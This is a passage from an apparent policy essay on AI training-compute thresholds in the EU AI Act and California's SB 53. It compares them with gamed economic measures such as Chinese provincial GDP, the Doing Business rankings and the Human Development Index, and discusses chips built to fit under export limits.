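One trillion of the 12 trillion tokens are synthetic. The developer used a larger model, with 400 billion parameters, to generate three trillion tokens, then kept the best third and published none of it. Generating all three trillion took 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the third it kept. Training the larger model had taken 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

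| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stages that SB 53 lists | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Also the synthetic data it kept | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Also the synthetic data it discarded (EU rule) | 1.13 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Also the larger model's training | 1.07 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Under the EU's rule, this model is above 10²⁵, so its provider must notify the Commission. If American lawmakers lowered their threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic wants, but kept SB 53's wording, a developer could argue that the same model was below it. If the developer published the three trillion synthetic tokens, the EU total would fall back to 8.9 × 10²⁴, although the model would be unchanged.

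These rules can also change quickly. In the spring of 2025 the Commission proposed a threshold of 10²² for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and in July it settled on 10²³. It raised the figure after noticing that several of the smaller models behind its first proposal came from academic groups and nonprofits. It considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the law was meant for.

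### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. In the EU, such a company becomes the provider of the new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original carried systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new model does too. The Commission set the threshold as a fraction instead of a fixed number because training a large model on a given amount of extra data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. It expects that few modifications exceed the threshold yet.

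SB 53 adds the compute used for a modification to that of the original run when determining whether a *model* is a frontier model, but it defines a frontier *developer* as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model that originally took 1.2 × 10²⁶. In the EU, the company takes on the full duties for a systemic-risk model because it used more than a third of the original compute (4 × 10²⁵), although it only has to document its own changes. In California, the new model is a frontier model because its total is 1.7 × 10²⁶. But the company used only half the threshold, so on a plain reading this model doesn't make it a frontier developer.

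The EU rule also depends on the original model's training compute, which the company modifying it may not know. If the company can't estimate it either, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, this is one-twelfth of the usual limit. A company that spent 10²⁵ FLOP on its modification would be a provider if the original developer kept its total secret, but not if the developer published it.

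### Who can check the count?

Governments publish their GDP figures and usually their methods. Nigeria issued detailed methodology notes with its new figures, and Kale said that a joint mission from the IMF, the World Bank and the African Development Bank had certified them first. Publication didn't prevent the errors in Nigeria's old figures, which were public for more than two decades. But anyone could see that those figures still rested on a survey of the 1990 economy, and could trust them less for that reason.

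Most AI developers don't publish their totals. A provider that crosses the EU threshold must give its estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of its method to the Commission, but not to the public. Providers may choose their own method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider whose true total was 1.13 × 10²⁵ could therefore estimate 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith and not notify the Commission.

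Outsiders have to estimate compute from clues such as a model's size and the number of chips its developer owns. Around the time the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Epoch AI counts pretraining and later training but, unlike the EU, leaves out the generation of synthetic data. Its projection of more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 would therefore be too low under the EU's rule, even if every estimate behind it were right.

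California's yearly review must consider outside verification, which would be difficult. A cloud company can see how many chip-hours a customer has bought, but usually not whether the chips were used to train a model, generate data for it or answer users. Even SB 53's shorter list requires separating training from everything else. To check a total under the EU's rule, an inspector would also have to find out which synthetic data went into which model, and how much of it the developer threw away. Only the developer is likely to have those records.

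## Have countries or AI developers gamed the number?

A developer could report a false total if nobody else can check its records. National governments have long been in a similar position with their GDP figures, and economists have found ways to detect some of the exaggeration. Lying is only one way to game a number, though. A factory can meet its quota with useless goods, and a government that would lose money by crossing a threshold can keep its figures below it. An audit is most likely to catch lying, because the useless goods do exist and a figure just under a threshold may be accurate.

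### False reports of growth

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared the economic growth that governments reported with the growth in night-time light recorded by satellites. Night lights tend to grow with the economy, and governments can't alter the satellite records. Governments of every kind like to report fast growth, but autocrats have more power over their statisticians. In an extreme case, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because their results were unwelcome.

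The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For each type of regime, Martinez estimated an elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when night lights increase by 1 percent. If lights respond to growth in the same way everywhere and all governments are honest, the elasticity should not depend on how free a country is. But autocracies reported more growth than freer countries did for the same increase in light. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent becomes 2.7 percent in the official figures.

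The weak point is the assumption that lights respond in the same way everywhere. In satellite data from this period, lights follow GDP poorly outside cities, so autocracies might look dishonest merely because more of their economic activity is rural. Martinez allowed for differences in economic structure and level of development, and the gap remained. It was also larger where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate, which a working-paper version lists as years of low growth, the period before an election and the period after a country loses eligibility for foreign aid. There is no obvious reason for street lighting to follow that pattern. Still, the 35 percent is an average over many regimes and years, so it can't show that any particular government lied.

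The evidence on China's provinces is more direct, because two sets of officials measured the same economy. Provincial governments estimate their own GDP, and the National Bureau of Statistics estimates the country's. Local officials earn rewards for meeting growth and investment targets, and they control local statisticians' budgets and promotions. Chen, Chen and colleagues added up the provincial figures in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019). The sum was 4 to 6 percent below national GDP in the mid-1990s, overtook it after 2003, and stayed about 5 percent above it from 2006.

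On the production side, the provinces' excess over the national figures was all in industry. On the spending side it was in investment, where by 2016 the provinces' total exceeded the national one by about 13 percent of GDP. Their figures for consumption, which officials were not rewarded for, matched the national ones. The survey behind the industrial figures has a similar excess. In 2007 the large firms in it reported more value added than the national bureau's total for all of industry, which also includes small firms and the self-employed, so the bureau must have adjusted the survey's figures down.

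It is fairly certain that the provincial figures were too high, since the national bureau didn't accept them. Some of the excess could come from honest double counting of companies that operate in several provinces, but that wouldn't explain why the sum of the provincial figures used to be too low.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the bureau's corrections were about right until 2007 or 2008 and too small afterwards. To test this, they re-estimated the output of industrial, construction and trading firms from value-added tax records. They estimate that GDP growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points below the official rate. In a second test, they measured how local GDP had moved with electricity use, rail freight, night lights and other indicators before 2008, then used those indicators to predict GDP in later years. The two tests gave similar corrections. But the first depends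 on how consistently officials collected the tax, and the second assumes that the pre-2008 relationships still held. If China moved toward services that need little freight or electricity, the second test would make accurate growth figures look exaggerated. The 1.8-point estimate is therefore much less certain than the provincial excess.

### Useless steel

In 1958 China's leaders decided to double the country's steel output in a single year, from 5.35 million tons to 10.7 million. The target was part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize rapidly, and Mao treated steel output as a measure of how fast China was catching up with Britain. The existing mills couldn't produce that much, so local officials had people build small furnaces in villages, schools and backyards. Tens of millions of people worked at them. Where they had no ore, they melted scrap, cooking pots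 and tools.

The government announced 11.08 million tons for the year, which met the target and was more than double the earlier output. But only about 8 million tons were good enough for industry to use, so usable output had risen by about half.

Much of the useless metal really existed, so an inspector could have confirmed the total by weighing it. In some villages, people melted sound iron pots into brittle lumps that counted toward the target. The furnaces also took workers away from the harvest. The economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang later attributed about a third of the collapse in grain output to the diversion of labor and other resources from farming. Excessive state grain purchases were another major cause of the famine that followed, which killed tens of millions of people. Historians don't dispute this outline, but the split between good and bad steel is less exact because it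 comes from official statistics, which were unusually poor in that period.

A compute threshold gives developers no reason to inflate their totals, since a higher total only brings them more duties, though a subsidy for the largest training runs might encourage it.

### Staying under the IDA cut-off

The World Bank's income cut-off for IDA, its fund for poor countries, resembles a compute threshold more closely because it creates a reason to keep a number low. Most governments want to report growth, but one that depends on cheap loans may prefer to look poor. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, examined whether governments underreport their national income to keep access to such loans. They expected the incentive to be strongest in countries that depend heavily on aid.

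One way to look for manipulation is to count how many reported incomes fall just below a cut-off and how many fall just above it. Without manipulation, the two counts should be roughly equal within a narrow band. If the band held 100 reports, a split of 60 to 40 or wider, in either direction, would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. It would happen more often if many of the reports came from the same few countries in successive years. There aren't many poor countries, so only a large excess would be convincing.

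Even a large excess wouldn't prove intent. A statistical office with an old base year can underestimate national income for years without trying to, as Ghana's did. Ghana then published the revision that moved it into a higher income class, although a government seeking aid would have reason not to. The reward for staying under the line is also limited, because IDA tightens its terms only after a country has been above the line for more than two years. Governments do have an incentive to underreport, but this is the least firmly established of the cases involving countries, and a statistical pattern can't show that a particular government underreported its income to keep its loans.

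Economists have much clearer evidence of firms staying under a legal threshold in France, where many labor law obligations begin at 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that far more firms had 49 employees than 50. Later research with payroll records found a smaller pile-up, which suggests that some of these firms were underreporting their workers rather than limiting hiring. A cluster of training runs just below a compute threshold would be similarly ambiguous, because developers might have trained smaller models or left some of their compute out of the count.

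### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's yearly *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The ranking combined indicators such as the time needed to start a business and to pay taxes. In the final draft of the 2018 edition, China had fallen from 78th to 85th. The Bank was then asking its member countries, including China, for more capital.

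The Bank later hired lawyers to investigate what happened next. According to Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, senior officials and their aides looked for ways to improve China's position. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. Another idea was to use whichever of Beijing and Shanghai scored better, instead of averaging the two, but that would have raised competing countries' scores as well.

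In the end a small group searched China's data for entries that someone could reasonably question. They changed three, which affected the indicators for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, and its rank returned to 78th, the same as the year before.

One change gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about what the law did, so the group could defend the new score. No other country had the same law, so no other score would change. A composite index contains many entries like this, and people who want a different result can pick the ones that are easiest to alter. Averaging dilutes each change, but countries in the middle of the table were so close together that less than a point could separate countries by seven places.

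The 2020 edition had similar problems. In a draft, Jordan was the most improved country and Saudi Arabia came second. After a team member confirmed on a visit that Jordan's reforms were genuine, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead, by adding a point for its treatment of debts and lowering the estimated time its new sales tax took. The team also changed the data for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax, but this didn't affect its rank. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points because a manager refused to count three of its reforms. The manager told the investigators that he distrusted the Azeri government and still thought the decision was right. The investigators accepted that some of his changes were "plausibly justifiable" and had broken only unwritten rules.

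The evidence that staff altered the data is strong. The investigators collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They did not recheck the data, but the World Bank (2020) had already published corrections, verified by its internal auditors, for the four countries.

Who was responsible is more disputed. Machen and colleagues concluded that Georgieva had played a key role in the changes for China, but found no proof that the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had directly ordered any. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said in a statement that she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her (IMF, 2021). The IMF's board held its own review and decided that the review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, as Kurtenbach (2021) reported in *IMF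 backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*.

The investigators also said they were not accusing Chinese or other government officials of misconduct. Chinese officials had lobbied hard about the ranking, but the people who changed the numbers worked for the Bank, which published them. The Bank wanted China's support for its request for capital, and it sold advice to governments, including on how to do better in the report. Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the events confirmed his earlier concern that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

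The World Bank (2021) ended *Doing Business* on September 16, 2021. The investigators had recommended written procedures, regular outside audits and the release of the underlying data. Counting operations leaves officials less room for judgment than scoring a loan law does. But some AI rules still require judgment. For example, the European Commission decides whether a provider has shown that its model is less capable than expected from its compute, and a company or a government could lobby over that decision too.

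### Chips built to fit under a limit

The clearest case in AI concerns hardware. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a license if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on.

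Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It can also exchange exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a license. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then made the same kind of change to its next chip, the H100, and sold the result as the H800.

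In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange limit. The new rule used the processing score alone for the most powerful chips and also considered processing per square millimeter for weaker ones. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just below 2,400, one of the new thresholds.

| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | License under 2022 rule? | License under 2023 rule? |
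|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 had faster memory than the H100, which helps a chip run trained models, but the 2023 rule didn't measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license, and in July it promised to grant such licenses.

The specifications are public, and Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's test, so nobody has to infer what happened from night lights or a statistical excess. Building a chip to meet the test was also legal, and manufacturers have an incentive to do so when a rule specifies exactly what they may sell.

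The slower connections did hamper large training runs, which need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But buyers could partly work around this problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software designed to reduce the delays. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It was among the best openly available models when it came out in December 2024. Ansari adds that the export controls have no built-in way to stop a restricted buyer from combining many weaker chips or renting equivalent computing power through the cloud.

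The 2022 rule was easy to design around because it covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia could reduce whichever specification mattered less to its sales. The costlier duties in the American state laws also have two conditions, one on compute and one on revenue. A company might use slightly less compute to avoid the safety framework requirement, though it probably wouldn't give up revenue to do so.

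### Has a developer kept a training run below a threshold?

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that companies may find "creative ways" to account for their compute, but it cites no developer that has done so. The warning is a reasonable conjecture based on companies' incentives and experience in other regulated fields.

Internal documents or a witness could prove a case of gaming, as they did at the World Bank. A cluster of totals just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would be weaker evidence, and outsiders can't look for one properly because most developers don't publish their totals. An outside estimate that might be wrong by a factor of two can't tell a run of 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from one of 1.05 × 10²⁶. Regulators are not much better placed to detect gaming. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' figures, and that none has an independent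 technical way to check them.

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP shows that capable models can fall below the American threshold, but not that Anthropic aimed for this. The company volunteered the information and used it to argue for a lower threshold, which a company trying to escape the rules would be unlikely to do. Efficient methods and a limited supply of chips are enough to explain the figures.

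The incentive to stay below a threshold also differs by jurisdiction. In California, a developer that already has one model above 10²⁶ gains little by keeping the next one below it. In Europe, a provider whose only large model stays below 10²⁵ avoids all the systemic-risk duties. The leading companies are already well past 10²⁵, so the incentive is probably strongest for mid-sized companies whose best model would be their first to cross the European threshold.

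The possible methods fall into a few general categories. A developer could leave work out of its count, divide the work so that no single count reaches the threshold, replace training with computation the law doesn't cover, or move to a country with laxer rules. Legal scholars and policy researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Monitoring below the threshold.** Regulators would also watch compute use under the line, to spot developers that split up or outsource their training.
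- **Checks by cloud companies.** Providers would verify who their large customers are and raise a warning when a customer's chip-hours reach a set fraction of a threshold. A customer could still spread its work over several providers, and a developer with its own chips has no provider.
- **Additional criteria.** A law could also cover models on the basis of test results, cost, energy use or how widely people rely on them.
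- **A safety buffer.** Legislators would set the threshold lower than they otherwise would, to allow for improvements after the main training run.
- **Rules for modified models.** SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. With less fine-tuning it would have been a "derivative" of the original, so a small modification wouldn't have taken it outside the law.

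### Does less compute mean less danger?

Heim and Koessler argue that a developer that cuts compute usually ends up with a weaker and safer model. If they are right, evasion would matter less. They add that a developer might be able to lower a benchmark score, by contrast, without making the model much less capable.

Their argument is convincing for large cuts. In the earlier scaling-law example, reducing a run from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP raises the removable part of the model's prediction error by about 12 percent. A company that wanted to sell the best model would be reluctant to accept that much more error just to avoid some reports.

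However, cutting a training run from 1.05 × 10²⁶ to 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations raises the removable error by only about 0.35 percent. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, ordinary progress makes up the difference in a little over three weeks. The cut puts the model below the American threshold but leaves it about as dangerous as before. The argument is therefore weakest near the threshold, where a developer gives up the least by staying below it.

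It can also fail when a developer has a substitute for training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Gains of that size would easily outweigh a 7 percent cut, but a developer would normally want them even without a threshold. The threshold makes matters worse only if it pushes developers to put more effort into substitutes than they otherwise would, and people outside the companies can't easily tell whether it does.

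Heim and Koessler classify better algorithms as natural progress rather than circumvention. That is fair as a judgment of motive, but a model that gets more capability from the same compute is equally dangerous whatever the developer's reasons.

Finally, the argument doesn't apply if a developer reduces only the reported number, because the model stays the same. A developer could do this by reporting a false total, or lawfully, for example by publishing synthetic data so that the EU no longer requires the compute used to generate it to be counted. China's national bureau could correct the provinces' figures because it could check them against firms' survey returns, economic censuses and other records. For training runs, the nearest equivalents are cloud companies' billing records and electricity use, both of which Ansari rates as usable now for rough monitoring. In tests where nobody was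 trying to disguise AI training, software identified it from such signals with 95 percent accuracy. Electricity use alone can't distinguish a training run from a climate simulation, and no published study has measured how often it would raise a false alarm.

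## Do composite indices do better?

Economists have argued for more than thirty years about the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes, and about the effects of combining several measures into one number. Some researchers now want to build a similar index for AI.

Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist and former finance minister, created the HDI for the first *Human Development Report*. At first he had doubts about using such a crude number. But his friend Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, recalls in The Independent that Haq thought people would go back to gross national product (GNP) whenever they needed a summary if the report offered only tables of social statistics. Haq wanted a rival with "the same level of vulgarity" as GNP that took some notice of how people live. Sen opposed reducing human development to one number. According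 to Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005), he changed his mind when he saw how much attention the report received.

### Calculating the HDI

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give a minimum and a maximum for each of four indicators. A country's score on an indicator is the share of the distance from the minimum to the maximum that it has covered:

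score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The table applies this to an invented country.

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Invented country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years | 72 years | 0.800 |
| Expected schooling (for a child starting school now) | 0 years | 18 years | 13.5 years | 0.750 |
| Mean schooling (of adults aged 25 and over) | 0 years | 15 years | 9 years | 0.600 |
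| GNI per capita, adjusted for local prices | $100 | $75,000 | $10,000 | 0.696 |

For income, the UNDP uses logarithms, because an extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The invented country's income score is therefore ln(10,000 / 100) / ln(75,000 / 100), or 4.61 / 6.62. The UNDP averages the two schooling scores, which gives 0.675 for education, and then takes the geometric mean of the three parts:

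HDI = (0.800 × 0.675 × 0.696)^(1/3) ≈ 0.72

This puts the country in the "high" class, which runs from 0.700 to 0.799. Countries below 0.550 are "low", those from 0.550 to 0.699 are "medium", and those at 0.800 or above are "very high".

Until 2010 the UNDP took an ordinary average of the three scores. For the invented country the two methods give almost the same result, because its three scores are similar. But a country with 0.95 for health, 0.95 for education and 0.27 for income would also average 0.72, while its geometric mean is only 0.62. The UNDP switched to the geometric mean so that good results in two areas could no longer fully make up for a bad result in the third.

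The minimums and maximums also affect the scores, and some are better justified than others. The minimum life expectancy of 20 has some evidence behind it, because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one. The maximum of 85 is a target, which Hong Kong and a few very small countries have already passed. The HDI ignores income above $75,000 per person, a level that nine countries exceeded in 2023.

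In its first few years, the index set its limits by the best- and worst-performing countries at the time. *Composite Indices of Human Well-being* (McGillivray and Noorbakhsh 2004) explains that a country could therefore improve on every indicator and still get a lower score if the worst-performing countries had improved more. The UNDP switched to fixed limits in 1994 to prevent this.

### The price of a year of life

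Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies a price for a year of life expectancy. If life expectancy in the invented country fell from 72 to 71, its health score would fall from 0.800 to 0.785. Raising income from $10,000 to about $10,945 would return the HDI to its original value. So in this country's HDI, a year of life expectancy is worth about $945 of yearly income per person.

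The price depends heavily on how rich the country is. Here is the same calculation for two more invented countries.

| Income per person | Life expectancy | Income that makes up for losing one year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 52 | $27 | 5% |
| $10,000 | 72 | $945 | 9% |
| $60,000 | 82 | $6,630 | 11% |

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, calculated these prices for real countries using the 2010 version of the HDI. The price of a year of life was 51 cents in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person and cut a year off the average life would have raised the country's HDI. The richest country's income was 460 times Zimbabwe's, but its price for a year of life was more than 17,000 times as high.

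Zimbabwe's figure is so extreme partly because the UNDP had set the minimum income at $163. Zimbabwe's income was about $176, so its income score was close to zero, and a 1 percent rise in income increased that score by about 13 percent. With today's minimum of $100, the price of a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been about seven times higher, though still under $4. The UNDP presumably did not intend its choice of minimum to lower the price this much.

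When the UNDP switched to the geometric mean, it fixed one fault in the index but made another worse, because the switch also lowered the price in all but eight of the 169 countries. The journal version of this research, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012), adds that the new formula values extra schooling at many times what it adds to people's earnings.

Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the new index, argued that it was a mistake to calculate money prices from the HDI at all. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that the UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked how the old one let countries trade one good for another, so it could hardly say that trade-offs didn't matter. Ravallion preferred an index designed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's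 indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly.

Ravallion is right that every composite index has trade-offs, whether or not its designers calculate them. How much they matter depends on what people do with the index. A newspaper reader who sees a country at 0.72 doesn't have to accept that a year of life is worth $945. But if a law gave aid to countries below 0.700, that price would help determine which countries received it.

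### Does it add anything to income?

In 1991 Mark McGillivray asked whether the HDI provided much information beyond income. Across 119 countries, the HDI had a correlation of 0.859 with the logarithm of GNP per person, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.889. He concluded that the index was largely redundant for many groups of countries.

The HDI overlaps less with income among countries at similar levels of development. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh found that in the 2002 edition, the HDI had a correlation of 0.92 with its own income component across all countries, but only 0.66 within the medium class and 0.57 within the low class. In the low class, schooling and income were practically unrelated. The narrower range weakens these correlations, just as it weakens the link between compute and capability near a threshold. A composite index therefore adds the most information in close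 cases, where an official needs it.

Unfortunately, close cases are also where the choice of weights matters most. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh tried eleven arbitrary sets of weights on the full sample, including some that left out a component, and every version had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original. Cahill (2005), in *Is the Human Development Index Redundant?*, got similar results and pointed out that they could mean either that the HDI is robust, because the weights hardly matter, or that it is redundant, because one or two of its components would be enough.

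Neither reading helps much with two countries close to a cut-off. If one has better schools and the other has longer lives, which one ranks higher depends on the weights. The UNDP weights the three parts equally because people are unlikely to agree on any other weights, but McGillivray and Noorbakhsh think equal weights are almost certainly wrong.

The index also leaves out things many people would count as part of development, such as political rights and safety from violence. One critic observed that a person who lived a long time in a prison with a good library would do well on the HDI. Adding these would require more weights, and data that many countries don't have.

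### Countries in the wrong class

The UNDP did not design its development classes for legal or commercial use, but others adopted them anyway. From 2001 the drug company Merck gave discounts of up to 90 percent to countries in the low class and 75 percent to those in the medium class. Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, in *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* (2011), examined how many of 99 countries were in the wrong class. They used the version of the index before 2010, which had cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.8, and they looked at three possible causes:

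- **Revised data.** They compared the figures that the UNDP first published with its later corrections. Errors of this size would put about 11 percent of countries in the wrong class.
- **Changes of formula.** They calculated scores with the three formulas that the UNDP had used since 1990. Treating the differences as error, they estimated that 21 percent were in the wrong class.
- **Cut-offs that stayed the same.** When the UNDP changed the formula, it kept the cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.8. This misplaced 34 percent.

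Only the 11 percent is data error in the usual sense. The 21 percent comes from treating every revision of the formula as noise, even though the UNDP meant the revisions as improvements. The 34 percent is based on the assumption that the original cut-offs were right. Egypt and Morocco were the countries nearest to 0.5 in 1990, and by the later formula they would have scored about 0.55, so Wolff and colleagues moved the lower cut-off to 0.55. The same method put the upper cut-off at 0.70. A referee suggested a different method that would have given 0.62 and 0.76. The exact share is therefore debatable, but changing the formula clearly changes what a fixed cut-off means.

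The errors were large compared with the gaps between countries. Data revisions typically moved a score by about 0.026. If today's index were equally noisy, the invented country at 0.72 would have about a one in five chance of having a true score below 0.700. With the formula changes included, the average country's rank was uncertain by about nine places.

Wolff and colleagues also noticed that developing countries' scores were spread fairly evenly in 1990 but had bunched around 0.5 and 0.8 by 2006. This could be a sign of gaming, and they warn that the cut-offs give governments a reason to adjust their data. But they didn't investigate the cause, and changes to the formula might explain some of the bunching. They wanted the UNDP to stop sorting countries into classes. The UNDP responded that its new method and classes were robust, according to the Royal Economic Society's *The Questionable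 Reliability Of International Statistics* (2011). The UNDP still publishes four classes.

### Sen's defence

Sen called the index crude in the 1999 *Human Development Report* and admitted that he had not seen much merit in it at first, according to Outlook India's *For Statisticians Only*. In The Independent he describes it as a very limited indicator and says that people should not confuse it with Haq's whole approach. For Sen, the reports' main achievement was the wealth of other information in them. The index got people to open the reports, where they could also read about infant deaths, literacy and much else.

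This is a good answer to McGillivray. If the aim is to make governments care about schools and clinics, it hardly matters that the ranking resembles one by income. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh accept that redundancy matters much less for an index meant for advocacy. But the defence doesn't extend to using the index as a legal cut-off, because a lender that applies a cut-off at 0.700 doesn't need to read the tables, and the publicity doesn't help a country at 0.699.

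### Energy in Morris's index

The historian Ian Morris borrowed the HDI's basic design to compare societies over the past 16,000 years. According to Princeton University Press, which published *The Measure of Civilization*, the index has four parts: energy capture per person, organization, information technology and war-making capacity. Morris measured organization by the size of a society's largest city. For each part, a society scores up to 250 points, the maximum being for the highest level any society had reached by 2000.

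The weights are equal, but for nearly all of history energy makes up most of the total. In 2000 Americans used about 228,000 kilocalories per person per day, counting fuel and materials as well as food. Morris's estimate for the Roman Empire around AD 1 is 31,000, which is worth 34 points. Rome had about a million inhabitants, compared with nearly 27 million in Tokyo in 2000, so it gets about 9 points for organization. War-making and information technology together add less than one point, because Roman legions and scribes score very low compared with nuclear weapons and computers. Energy therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the Roman total. A review on the blog Diplomatizzando also notes that energy makes up the largest part of the index.

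For ancient societies, Morris's four-part index gives much the same results as Leslie White's measure, which counted only energy. A component's effective weight depends on how it has grown as well as on its assigned weight. An AI index that scored every model against the current best would have a similar problem. If models had recently become thousands of times better at one skill and only twice as good at another, the slower-growing skill would supply nearly all of an older model's score.

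### Separate tests and dashboards

The United Nations applies three tests, without averaging the results, to decide which countries are classed as least developed. Those countries get trade preferences and other help. The figures below are from the 2024 review.

| Criterion | To join the group | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| GNI per capita | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human Assets Index (health and education) | 60 or less | 66 or more |
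| Economic and Environmental Vulnerability Index | 36 or more | 32 or less |

A country joins only if it meets all three criteria. To become eligible to leave, it must normally meet two of the three leaving criteria at two reviews in a row, three years apart. The gap between the joining and leaving thresholds, and the need to pass twice, keep a country from moving in and out of the group because of one good harvest or one revised statistic.

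Separate tests show where a country is weak. Tuvalu has long had enough income and good enough health and education to leave the UN's least developed country category, but it is one of the most vulnerable countries in the world because it is small, remote and barely above sea level. Governments at the UN have repeatedly postponed its departure. An average would have combined that vulnerability with Tuvalu's good results, and governments would have had to separate them again to see what they were arguing about.

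This system still involves trade-offs. A country can leave after meeting two of the three tests, however badly it fails the third. It can also leave on income alone if its income is at least twice the usual threshold. Equatorial Guinea, an oil producer with poor health and education, did so in 2017. Two of the three tests are also composite indices with their own weights.

A dashboard goes further and reports each result separately. In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on better measures of economic performance and social progress. Their 2009 report recommended a small dashboard for judging whether a country could sustain its well-being. They compared a single index to a car instrument that adds the speed to the fuel left, which is useless to a driver who needs to know both. The commission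 conceded that dashboards lack the appeal of one headline figure, and that appeal was why Haq had wanted the HDI.

A dashboard also can't trigger a legal duty by itself. Either a rule has to specify which combinations of figures count, or officials have to look at the figures and decide, which gives them more discretion than a formula does and makes their decisions harder to predict.

### Composite measures for AI

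The EU AI Act already contains something close to a dashboard. When the European Commission considers whether to designate a model as carrying systemic risk, it must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or related figures such as the cost, time or energy that training took;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
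- results on benchmarks, as well as the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex gives no weights and no passing score, so the Commission can act on a model that is dangerous in only one way. But a developer can't work out in advance what the Commission will decide.

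Three of the criteria on the list also overlap, because a model's training compute follows from its number of parameters and the amount of its training data. An equally weighted index built from the annex would therefore count the scale of training three times. Only the other four criteria could add information that compute doesn't provide.

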